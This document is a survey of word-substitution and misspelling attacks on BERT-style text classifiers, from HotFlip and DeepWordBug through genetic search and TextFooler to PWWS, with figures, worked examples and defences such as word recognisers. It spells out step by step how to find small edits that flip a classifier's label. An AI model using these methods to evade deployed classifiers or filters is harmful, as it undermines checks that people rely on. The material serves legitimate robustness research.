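# Word-substitution attacks on BERT-style language models and the defences against them

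## What an adversarial text is and how BERT-style classifiers work

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018 and that developers adapt to a task with labelled examples. These classifiers do well on ordinary text, but small changes of wording can make them fail. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) changed two words in "This film offers many delights and surprises", which a BERT classifier had labelled positive. The classifier labelled the new sentence, "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", negative. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) print a one-line review whose label flips when a single added letter changes "film"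 to "films".

Researchers call a text like this an adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that the model answers wrongly while the correct answer, as a person would judge it, stays the same. A word-substitution attack searches for such an example by replacing words, and the model under attack is called the target model. Whether the altered texts keep their meaning is disputed, since a substitution such as replacing "many" with "enough" can change it.

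### How BERT turns a text into a label

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no human labels, only a large body of text: 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the word positions at random, and the model has to predict the original word at each of them from the words on both sides. In 80% of these cases a blank marker takes the word's place, in 10% a random word does, and in the remaining 10% the original word stays. So if the procedure picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model usually receives the sentence with a blank at the end, but occasionally "my dog is apple" or the untouched original. The mixture has a purpose. Blanks never occur in the texts that the finished classifier has to handle, and a model trained only on blanks would be poorly matched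 to them. (A second exercise, predicting whether one passage follows another, ran alongside.)

A model trained to fill blanks in this way is called a masked language model. Attackers later found these models useful because they can also generate fluent replacements for words.

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words break into several. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on "less" to show that it continues a word. Replacing a common word with a rare synonym can therefore turn one token into two or three, which changes the model's input more than a reader would notice. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still lists sensitivity to tokenization among the features that set language apart from images.

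Each token then becomes a vector (a list of numbers). The smaller of the two original BERT models passes these vectors through 12 layers and has 110 million parameters; the larger has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Every layer updates the vector at each position with information from all the other positions, both left and right. A special marker precedes the text, and after fine-tuning, its final vector (768 numbers in the smaller model) serves as a summary of the whole text.

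Fine-tuning is the second stage. The developer adds one small layer on top: a table of weights with one row per label. Multiplying the summary vector by each row gives one number per label, the logit. For a two-label task this adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, although fine-tuning goes on to adjust all the other parameters as well. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

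p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit for label k. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The classifier returns the label with the highest logit, so an attacker needs only to push the wrong logit slightly above the right one.

Fine-tuning is also quick. Devlin and colleagues report that, starting from the pretrained model, any of their results can be replicated in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors. One consequence for security is that anyone can download the pretrained model from which a target was built.

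### The formal definition

Let F be the classifier, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, count x′ as a valid adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) write the first condition as F(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label. The two versions are equivalent when the classifier labels x correctly, and attacks normally start from such texts.

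The definition of an adversarial text allows any wrong label. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call an attack that aims for any wrong label untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

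The similarity condition stands in for a human judgement that the correct answer has not changed. It is an imperfect substitute, because two texts can be close in meaning and still have different correct answers. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Jin and colleagues give a more practical example. "A kid with a red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the correct answer even though the two words are close in meaning.

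### Why text is harder to alter than an image

The idea of an adversarial example came from work on image classifiers. Pixel values are numbers, so an attacker with access to the model's weights can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the model's error. The attacker then shifts every pixel value slightly in that direction, with a cap on the size of each shift to keep the change invisible.

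Neither part of this method carries over to text. There is no word halfway between "film" and "movie", and a small step along the gradient from a word's vector generally lands at a point that corresponds to no word. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that subtracting one image from another is straightforward, but that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. The attacker has to search through combinations of replacements instead. A 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has 51²⁰ versions, or roughly 10³⁴. Most attacks therefore change one word at a time and keep the best replacement found so far, which takes at most 50 × 20 = 1,000 trials for the same review.

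Any reader who compares two different texts can spot the difference. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), text attacks typically allow perceptible changes but require the meaning to stay the same. This rule is much looser than a cap on pixel values, because a computer can check the cap exactly, whereas checking meaning takes either a person or an approximate score.

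### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. A score-based attack, often called "soft-label", uses only the output scores (logits or probabilities). A hard-label attack uses only the predicted label. "Black-box" can mean either score-based or hard-label, so the term alone does not identify the setting.

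The difference is large in practice. Suppose an attacker deletes "delights" from the review above and the probability of "positive" falls from 95% to 60%, while deleting "this" leaves it at 95%. A score-based attacker would then know to change "delights". A hard-label attacker would see only "positive" both times and learn very little. Many hard-label attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label, then restore it step by step towards the original.

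Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, describe the hard-label setting as the most restrictive and the most realistic. In their main comparison, they allow each attack only 100 queries, where a query is one call to the target model. White-box results are still useful to a defender because they indicate how effective attacks could be if the model leaked or the attacker could build a close copy.

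### Word vectors and sentence similarity

To replace a word, an attack first needs candidates. Before 2020, these usually came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

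Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to finding synonyms because opposites occur in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors are similar. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". An attack that chose substitutes using these vectors would often reverse the meaning of a review, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

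Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, devised a correction. They had dialogue systems in mind, which must not confuse a cheap restaurant with an expensive one. Their method takes existing vectors and adjusts them to minimise a sum of three penalties. With the distance d between two words defined as 1 minus their cosine, the penalties are:

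- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the pair apart until their vectors are at least at right angles;
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls the pair together;
- for each pair of words that were neighbours originally, any increase in their distance, which preserves what the vectors already encoded.

The 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs came from two lexical databases. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The adjustment also raised GloVe's correlation with human ratings of word similarity on the SimLex-999 test from 0.41 to 0.58, and that of a stronger set of vectors from 0.69 to 0.74. Individual human raters averaged 0.78. These counter-fitted embeddings became a standard source of candidate words for attacks.

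These methods still ignore context, because each word has a single vector whatever sentence it appears in. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, such a method may suggest "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor".

Attacks therefore usually check the whole sentence too, most of them with the Universal Sentence Encoder. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of this Google model, one more accurate and the other faster. Both turn a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. The attack encodes the original and the altered text, computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and rejects the change if it is below the threshold ε. Li, Xu and colleagues set ε at 0.84.

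This score is good for an automatic measure, but it can still be wrong for many individual pairs. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the encoder's two versions reached correlations of 0.78 and 0.72 with the human ratings. Cer and colleagues also recommended a formula based on the angle itself, whereas attacks commonly use the plain cosine, so thresholds from different papers may not be comparable. Jin and colleagues found the encoder less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 tokens, and most of the sentences in the sentence-pair data described below are that short.

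### How researchers measure an attack

If a classifier labels 909 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts it gets right, is 90.9%. The attacker ignores the 91 reviews that are already wrong and tries to alter the other 909 so that the classifier mislabels them. If this works for 795 of them, the classifier still gets 114 right. Its accuracy under attack, the share of all the texts it still gets right, is then 11.4% (114 out of 1,000). The attack success rate, the share of initially correct texts for which the attack worked, is 87.5% (795 out of 909). *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reported these two accuracies for a BERT classifier.

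Papers differ in the base they use. *S-GBT* (2026), for instance, computes accuracy under attack only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The case above then gives 114 out of 909, or 12.5%. The two methods give similar results here because the classifier was accurate before the attack. For a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the *S-GBT* method would give 50% instead of 40%.

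The share of words changed and the average number of queries per text usually accompany these numbers. Both matter because accuracy under attack depends on the attack and its limits as well as on the model. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, a BERT classifier for news topics kept an accuracy of 19.1% against one attack and 27.2% against another, with the same caps on changed words and queries. An attack without such caps will generally look stronger.

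### The recurring datasets

Six datasets are used repeatedly. Their average lengths come from Jin and colleagues, and for the two sentence-pair datasets they cover only the second sentence.

| Dataset | Texts and task | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews of businesses | Positive (4 or 5 stars), negative (1 or 2) | 152 |
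| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 20 |
| AG News | News titles with short descriptions | World, sports, business, science and technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs based on image captions: does the second follow from the first? | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 8 |
| MNLI | The same task, with sentences from speech, fiction and government reports | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 11 |

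One changed word is 5% of an average MR sentence and less than 0.5% of an average IMDB review, so a low percentage of changed words on IMDB can still mean ten or more substitutions. Long reviews also give an attacker many more words to try replacing. In SNLI, a single replacement changes an eighth of an average sentence, and it is often hard to find one that keeps the correct answer the same.

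## 2016 to 2018: the first attacks on text classifiers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted the gradient method from images to text in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They attacked a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and passes a running summary from each word to the next. Because this loop complicates computing gradients, they "unfolded" the network into a chain with one copy per word, which they could differentiate in the usual way.

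The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each of the 128 numbers in a word's vector would make the current label less likely. Adjusting the numbers directly would usually produce a vector that matches no word, so the attack searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose vector differs from the current one in the directions closest to those given by the gradient. It substitutes that word and repeats the process on other words until the label changes.

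This method fooled a film-review classifier on all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71. The researchers gave no figure for new reviews, only 78% of which the classifier labelled correctly before any attack. The method also ignores grammar and meaning, and in one case turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

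### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided having to preserve the meaning of altered text by leaving the original text unchanged and adding a sentence at the end. The models they attacked answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by selecting a span of its text. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after the attack appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

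Their main attack, AddSent, first alters the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it swaps "ABC" for "NBC" and "domestic" for "foreign", then picks a stock fake answer of a suitable type, such as "Central Park". About 50 rules combine the altered question and fake answer into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attack then tries up to five approved versions on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

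AddSent cut the average F1 score (which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer) of 16 published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. A second attack, AddAny, appends ten words that need not form a sentence, chosen by repeatedly querying the model. It cut the average for four models from 75.7% to 6.7%. People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when they saw one randomly chosen AddSent sentence.

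These models failed because they treated two different statements as equivalent. Word-substitution attacks exploit the opposite fault, in which a model treats two equivalent texts as different. A model could therefore improve on one kind of test without improving on the other.

Jia and Liang also retrained one model on passages with added sentences. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) later applied the same test to BERT. Training on perturbed word vectors gave the best scores on the altered passages, but mostly because the model had improved on ordinary passages.

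### HotFlip: ranking every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheap way to choose among all possible single changes. It is a white-box attack, and they designed it mainly for models that read text character by character. Such a model receives each character as a "one-hot" vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the character's place in the alphabet. Let e_a be the vector for symbol a, and let L be the loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct label. For a small change from x to x′, calculus gives the approximation

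L(x′) ≈ L(x) + (x′ − x) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the only change is a swap of a for b at position i, then x′ − x equals e_b − e_a at that position and zero everywhere else. So

estimated gain = (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

with the gradient taken at position i. For one-hot vectors this is just one entry of the gradient minus another. If the entry for "P" is 0.9 and the entry for "d" is 0.2, swapping "d" for "P" should raise the loss by about 0.7.

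A single backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient, gives every entry at once, which is enough to rank all the swaps. Testing the swaps individually would take far longer, because a 200-character text and a 70-symbol alphabet allow 200 × 69 = 13,800 of them, each needing its own call to the model. The formula also works for whole words, with e_a and e_b as word vectors.

To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising sequences of swaps at each step and computes a new gradient for each. On AG News, it fooled a character-level classifier on more than 90% of texts even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from World (57%) to Science and Technology (95%). The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

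The estimate is linear, so it is reliable only for small changes to the input. Replacing one symbol with another is a large change, and the loss may not change linearly across it. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that changing one character can move a word's internal vector a long way. After they changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to its vector included "moral" and "coral". The combined effect of several swaps may also differ from the sum of their separate estimates, because the first swap changes the gradient for the next. The beam search therefore recomputes the gradient. To generate training examples faster, the researchers applied many swaps from a single gradient, and they describe this version as weaker.

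Replacing whole words raised another difficulty, because the new word had to preserve the meaning. The researchers required a replacement to have a similar vector and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words such as "the". Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. They attributed the low yield to the strict rules, which left few candidates for the gradient to rank.

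HotFlip also starts from scratch on every text, as *White-to-Black* (2019) points out, and few outside attackers have white-box access.

### Deliberate misspellings

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that needs only the model's output scores. The attack first scores each word's importance. One method replaces the word with an "unknown" marker and measures the fall in the model's score. Others feed the model only the beginning or the end of the text and measure how much the score changes when one more word is added. The attack then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. Word-level models of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated everything outside it as the same unknown word, so they could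 not recognise "Comptuer" as "Computer".

Up to 30 character edits per text cut a recurrent model's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%. Choosing the words by gradient size instead lowered it only to 86.9%, which suggests that a gradient is a poor guide to how much a whole word matters. But 30 edits is a generous limit. News items in these tests averaged 41 words, so the attack could misspell most of the words in a typical item. One altered e-mail contained "woulg yuo hvae an", which a reader can decipher but would probably notice.

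Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, made fewer changes and tested them on commercial services. Their score-based version classifies each sentence separately to find those that most support the current label, then ranks the words in them by how much the score falls when each is deleted. For each important word it tries five alterations:

- inserting a space;
- deleting a letter;
- swapping two letters;
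- replacing a letter with a lookalike (such as "0" for "o") or a neighbour on the keyboard;
- replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe.

It keeps whichever lowers the score most, and gives up if the Universal Sentence Encoder similarity drops to 0.8 or below.

On IMDB reviews, TextBugger had a 100% success rate against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, and 70.1% against Google's. It changed only 1.2% of the words in the Amazon test, where DeepWordBug changed 10% and succeeded 68.1% of the time. In a study with 297 crowdworkers, readers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered texts. The researchers also tried the method used on images, shifting word vectors along the gradient and then taking the nearest real words. Its success rate on film reviews never exceeded about 41%, while TextBugger's white-box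 version achieved 80% to 95%. TextBugger could misspell words, which may explain part of that gap.

### Correcting the spelling first

Gao and colleagues tested an obvious defence, a spelling corrector. Their attack had cut a news classifier's accuracy from 88% to about 12% by inserting letters, and the corrector raised it back to 82%. When the attack instead deleted two letters from each chosen word, the corrector raised accuracy only to 34%.

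In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that BERT was more vulnerable to misspellings than a simpler word-level model. One well-chosen character edit cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word-level model's from 79.2% to 58.6%. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so each misspelling of "beautiful" produces a different set of pieces, which gives the attacker more options than a word-level model that treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word.

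Their defence is a small separate model that takes the whole sentence as input and predicts the intended words, which are then passed to BERT. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters has no effect on its input. If it cannot recognise a word, it can pass the word through unchanged, use a second model with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

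| Defence for BERT | Unaltered texts | One character edited | Two characters edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on misspelled examples chosen to fool the model | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with a second model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

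Replacing every unrecognised word with the neutral word "a" protected BERT best, even though the version with a second model misrecognised fewer words (6.9% against 10.6%). Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the method's low sensitivity, their term for the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word. The replacement also loses information. On a paraphrase-detection task, it lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 84%, partly because it overwrote correctly spelled names.

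A spelling checker has no misspelling to correct when an attacker replaces a word with another correctly spelled word. In the TextBugger experiments, Microsoft's spelling checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word substitutions, and the researchers suggested that attackers should use more of them.

### Alzantot's genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built a score-based attack entirely from such substitutions. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered versions of the same text, combines the better ones and makes random changes to the results.

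The basic operation, a mutation, changes one word:

1. The attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and discards any at a distance above 0.5.
3. A language model trained on a billion words of text scores how well each remaining candidate fits the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four.
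4. It queries the target model with each of the four and inserts the word that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The attack applies this operation to the original text 60 times to create 60 first-generation versions. It then measures each version's fitness, which is the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong label. If the fittest version already receives that label, the search stops.

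Otherwise, the fittest version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack creates the other 59. It draws two parents for each, favouring fitter versions. Crossover takes the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, and the resulting child then undergoes one mutation. The search fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes more than 20% of the words for reviews or 25% for sentence pairs. With these settings, a full run needs roughly 6,000 queries.

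The distance limit in step 2 is measured from the word currently in the text, so a word that changed twice could end up further from the original than the limit allows. The version in the software library *TextAttack* (2020) keeps this rule but does not change the same word twice.

Against a recurrent model with 90% clean accuracy, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews, which the researchers had cut to 100 words, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, changing "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and making three other replacements turned a negative label positive. On SNLI, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a simpler network. The sentences it could alter averaged nine words, so the cap on word changes allowed at most two.

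Repeating the mutation alone, without a population, succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed a larger share of the words, 19%. This baseline picks words at random, so it is weaker than the greedy attacks of 2019, which first rank words by importance. Researchers did not compare greedy and genetic search under equal constraints until 2020.

Twenty volunteers read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Alzantot and colleagues reported no such figure for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many mismatches the attack caused. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the volunteers rated the altered reviews 2.23 on average against the originals. The researchers called this difference small, but it is not far from the middle of the scale, so readers could see that the text had changed. Retraining the classifier on 1,000 altered reviews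 did not make it more robust.

### Evolutionary search after 2018

Other researchers extended the genetic search approach. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) used it to pursue several goals at once. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) adapted it for attackers who see only labels. Before the genetic search begins, that attack substitutes random synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can.

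This line of research was still active in June 2026, when *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presented GAversary. The attack mutates a text by hiding a word and searching counter-fitted embeddings for replacements that fit with up to four words on either side. Alzantot's attack instead searches for neighbours of the word itself. On MR, GAversary lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network (an older type of classifier) from 76.8% to 5.8%. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% under Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE and 59.8% under A2T, a gradient-guided attack that needs fewer queries. BERT held up better on AG News, where its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 73.2%.

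In the BERT test on MR, GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and used about twice as many queries as BAE. It also has no similarity or part-of-speech constraints. Its lead therefore comes from looser rules as well as any advantage of genetic search. Some of its replacements are plainly wrong. Singh and colleagues report that it repeatedly changed "the" to "per", and that all three attacks replaced proper nouns, for example changing "Melbourne" to other Australian cities.

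## 2019: synonym substitution reaches BERT

When BERT appeared, there was some reason to expect it to resist attacks better than older classifiers. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports a conjecture that pretraining on a large amount of text, about 3 billion tokens for BERT, may make a model more robust.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, tested BERT by replacing one word in each of 100 Yelp reviews. When they allowed only synonyms, the attack fooled an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) on 27% of the reviews, a smaller version of BERT without pretraining on 15%, and BERT on 6%. When they allowed any word in the vocabulary, the rates rose to 79% for the LSTM, 53% for the smaller model and 52% for BERT, so pretraining made almost no difference. These higher figures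 overstate the weakness, because the attack could change a review's meaning, for example by replacing "a good restaurant" with "a bad restaurant".

Pretraining also seemed to help with unfamiliar texts, though not ones chosen to fool the model. In one test in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), an LSTM's performance fell by over 35% on texts unlike its training data, while the performance of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text, went up.

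TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues released in the same summer as the one-word experiments, was a harder test because it could keep replacing words until the label changed.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler is a score-based attack. Like TextBugger, it deletes each word in turn to see how much the target model's score falls. It then replaces the words one at a time, starting with the most important.

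Let F_Y(X) be the model's score for the original label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is the fall in the score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the attack adds the rise in the score for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so the two brackets are equal and the second formula doubles the importance. Sorting words by such a score is called word importance ranking.

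The attack then removes stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranked list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The stop-word list in the software library TextAttack, copied from the released TextFooler code, also contains "no", "not" and "never", so the attack leaves these negations alone. For each remaining word, it takes four steps:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, keeping only those with a cosine of at least 0.7.
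2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each candidate into the text and discards those for which the Universal Sentence Encoder similarity is too low.
4. It queries the target model with the rest. If any of them change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label most and moves on to the next word.

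Here is an invented example, with invented scores. A classifier labels "A warm film with a clever script" positive, with a probability of 0.94. Deleting the words that are not stop words gives the following ranking:

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.46 (label changes) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| warm | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| script | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

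The attack starts with "clever". Suppose that "smart", "ingenious" and "shrewd" pass the filters and give probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.62. None of them changes the label, so the attack keeps "shrewd" and turns to "warm". "Hot" gives 0.41 and "toasty" gives 0.38, and both make the label negative. The sentence encoder rates the version with "hot" as closer to the original, so the result is "A hot film with a shrewd script". The attack has used 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (including the stop words) and five for the candidates.

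The released code differed slightly from the paper. According to notes in TextAttack, its minimum cosine similarity was 0.5 rather than 0.7, which let in looser synonyms. The code also had a bug that made the sentence check stricter. It did not divide the angle between the two sentence vectors by π, so the threshold of 0.5 limited the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. With the division, the same threshold would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees, which is hardly a restriction.

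### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, and the last two columns are for BERT.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
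| Yelp | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |

BERT held up better than the older models on all four datasets, and the attack had to change a larger share of the words to fool it. But BERT still misclassified most of the attacked texts. The attack changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review and nine or ten in a 43-word news item. On SNLI, BERT had no clear advantage. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, while two older models ended at 3.5% and 5.1%.

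The researchers also attacked classifiers that separate real from fake news articles, reducing BERT's accuracy to 19.3%. They found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier, but much harder to make a fake article look real, which is what someone spreading fake news would want.

Texts altered to fool one model often failed to fool others. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM. On SNLI its accuracy was lower, at 59% and 68% on texts that had fooled the two older models. An attacker therefore does best with access to the target model, at least for long reviews.

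In the human evaluation, two judges rated 100 altered MR sentences that had fooled the LSTM and 100 altered SNLI sentences that had fooled BERT. On a five-point scale for grammar, the average fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. People gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. Similarity of meaning, scored 1 for "similar" and 0.5 for "ambiguous", averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The evaluation did not cover the reviews or news items that had fooled BERT, and a later re-evaluation by other researchers was much less favourable.

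The automatic similarity scores were lower. Altered AG News items that fooled BERT had an average similarity of 0.57 to their originals, and MR sentences averaged 0.65. One likely reason is that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up.

### Does the ranking matter?

To find out how much the ranking contributed, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and to 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%.

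*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) found that ranking the words had a much smaller effect than in the TextFooler experiment. In one of its tests on BERT, using Yelp reviews and synonyms from a dictionary, the attack succeeded on 53.9% of the texts when it replaced words in random order and on 54.3% when it ranked them by deletion. This random attack could continue through the whole text, whereas the one in the TextFooler experiment had to stop after a fixed share of the words. So the ranking mostly reduces the number of changes an attack needs.

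*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reports results that fit this explanation. On IMDB, replacing words in random order succeeded against BERT 90.5% of the time and changed 13.3% of the words, while following the paper's own ranking succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 7.5%.

They also criticise ranking words by deleting them. Removing a word changes the meaning of the text, so a fall in the score may reflect the unnatural new sentence rather than the word's importance. Deletion also takes one query per word, so a long review needs many queries. Their alternative takes part of the ranking from a separate model that the attacker trains on other data. It then groups similar versions of the text and queries the target with only one from each group. With TextFooler's candidates and filters, this cut the average number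 of queries on IMDB from 1,130 to 750, with almost the same success rate.

### PWWS: ranking words by their best synonym

An important word may have no synonym that affects the classifier, but TextFooler tests a word's synonyms only when it reaches that word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presented PWWS, an attack that tests the synonyms before choosing the order in which to replace words.

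Its candidates come from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. For names of people, places and organisations, the attack adds the name of the same type that occurs most often in texts with other labels. It then computes two numbers for each word:

- ΔP, the fall in the probability of the correct label when the attack inserts the most damaging candidate;
- S, the word's saliency, which is the fall in that probability when an "unknown" marker replaces the word.

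The score that determines the order is

H = softmax(S) × ΔP

where the softmax runs over the saliencies of all the words in the text. The attack then inserts the chosen candidates, starting with the highest H, until the label changes. In practice, ΔP has more influence on the order than S. Saliencies can only lie between −1 and 1, and a word with a saliency of 0.5 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a word with 0.1, because e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The values of ΔP can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

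PWWS picks each substitute by testing candidates in the original text. TextFooler tests candidates in the text with earlier replacements already made, so it can account for how changes combine.

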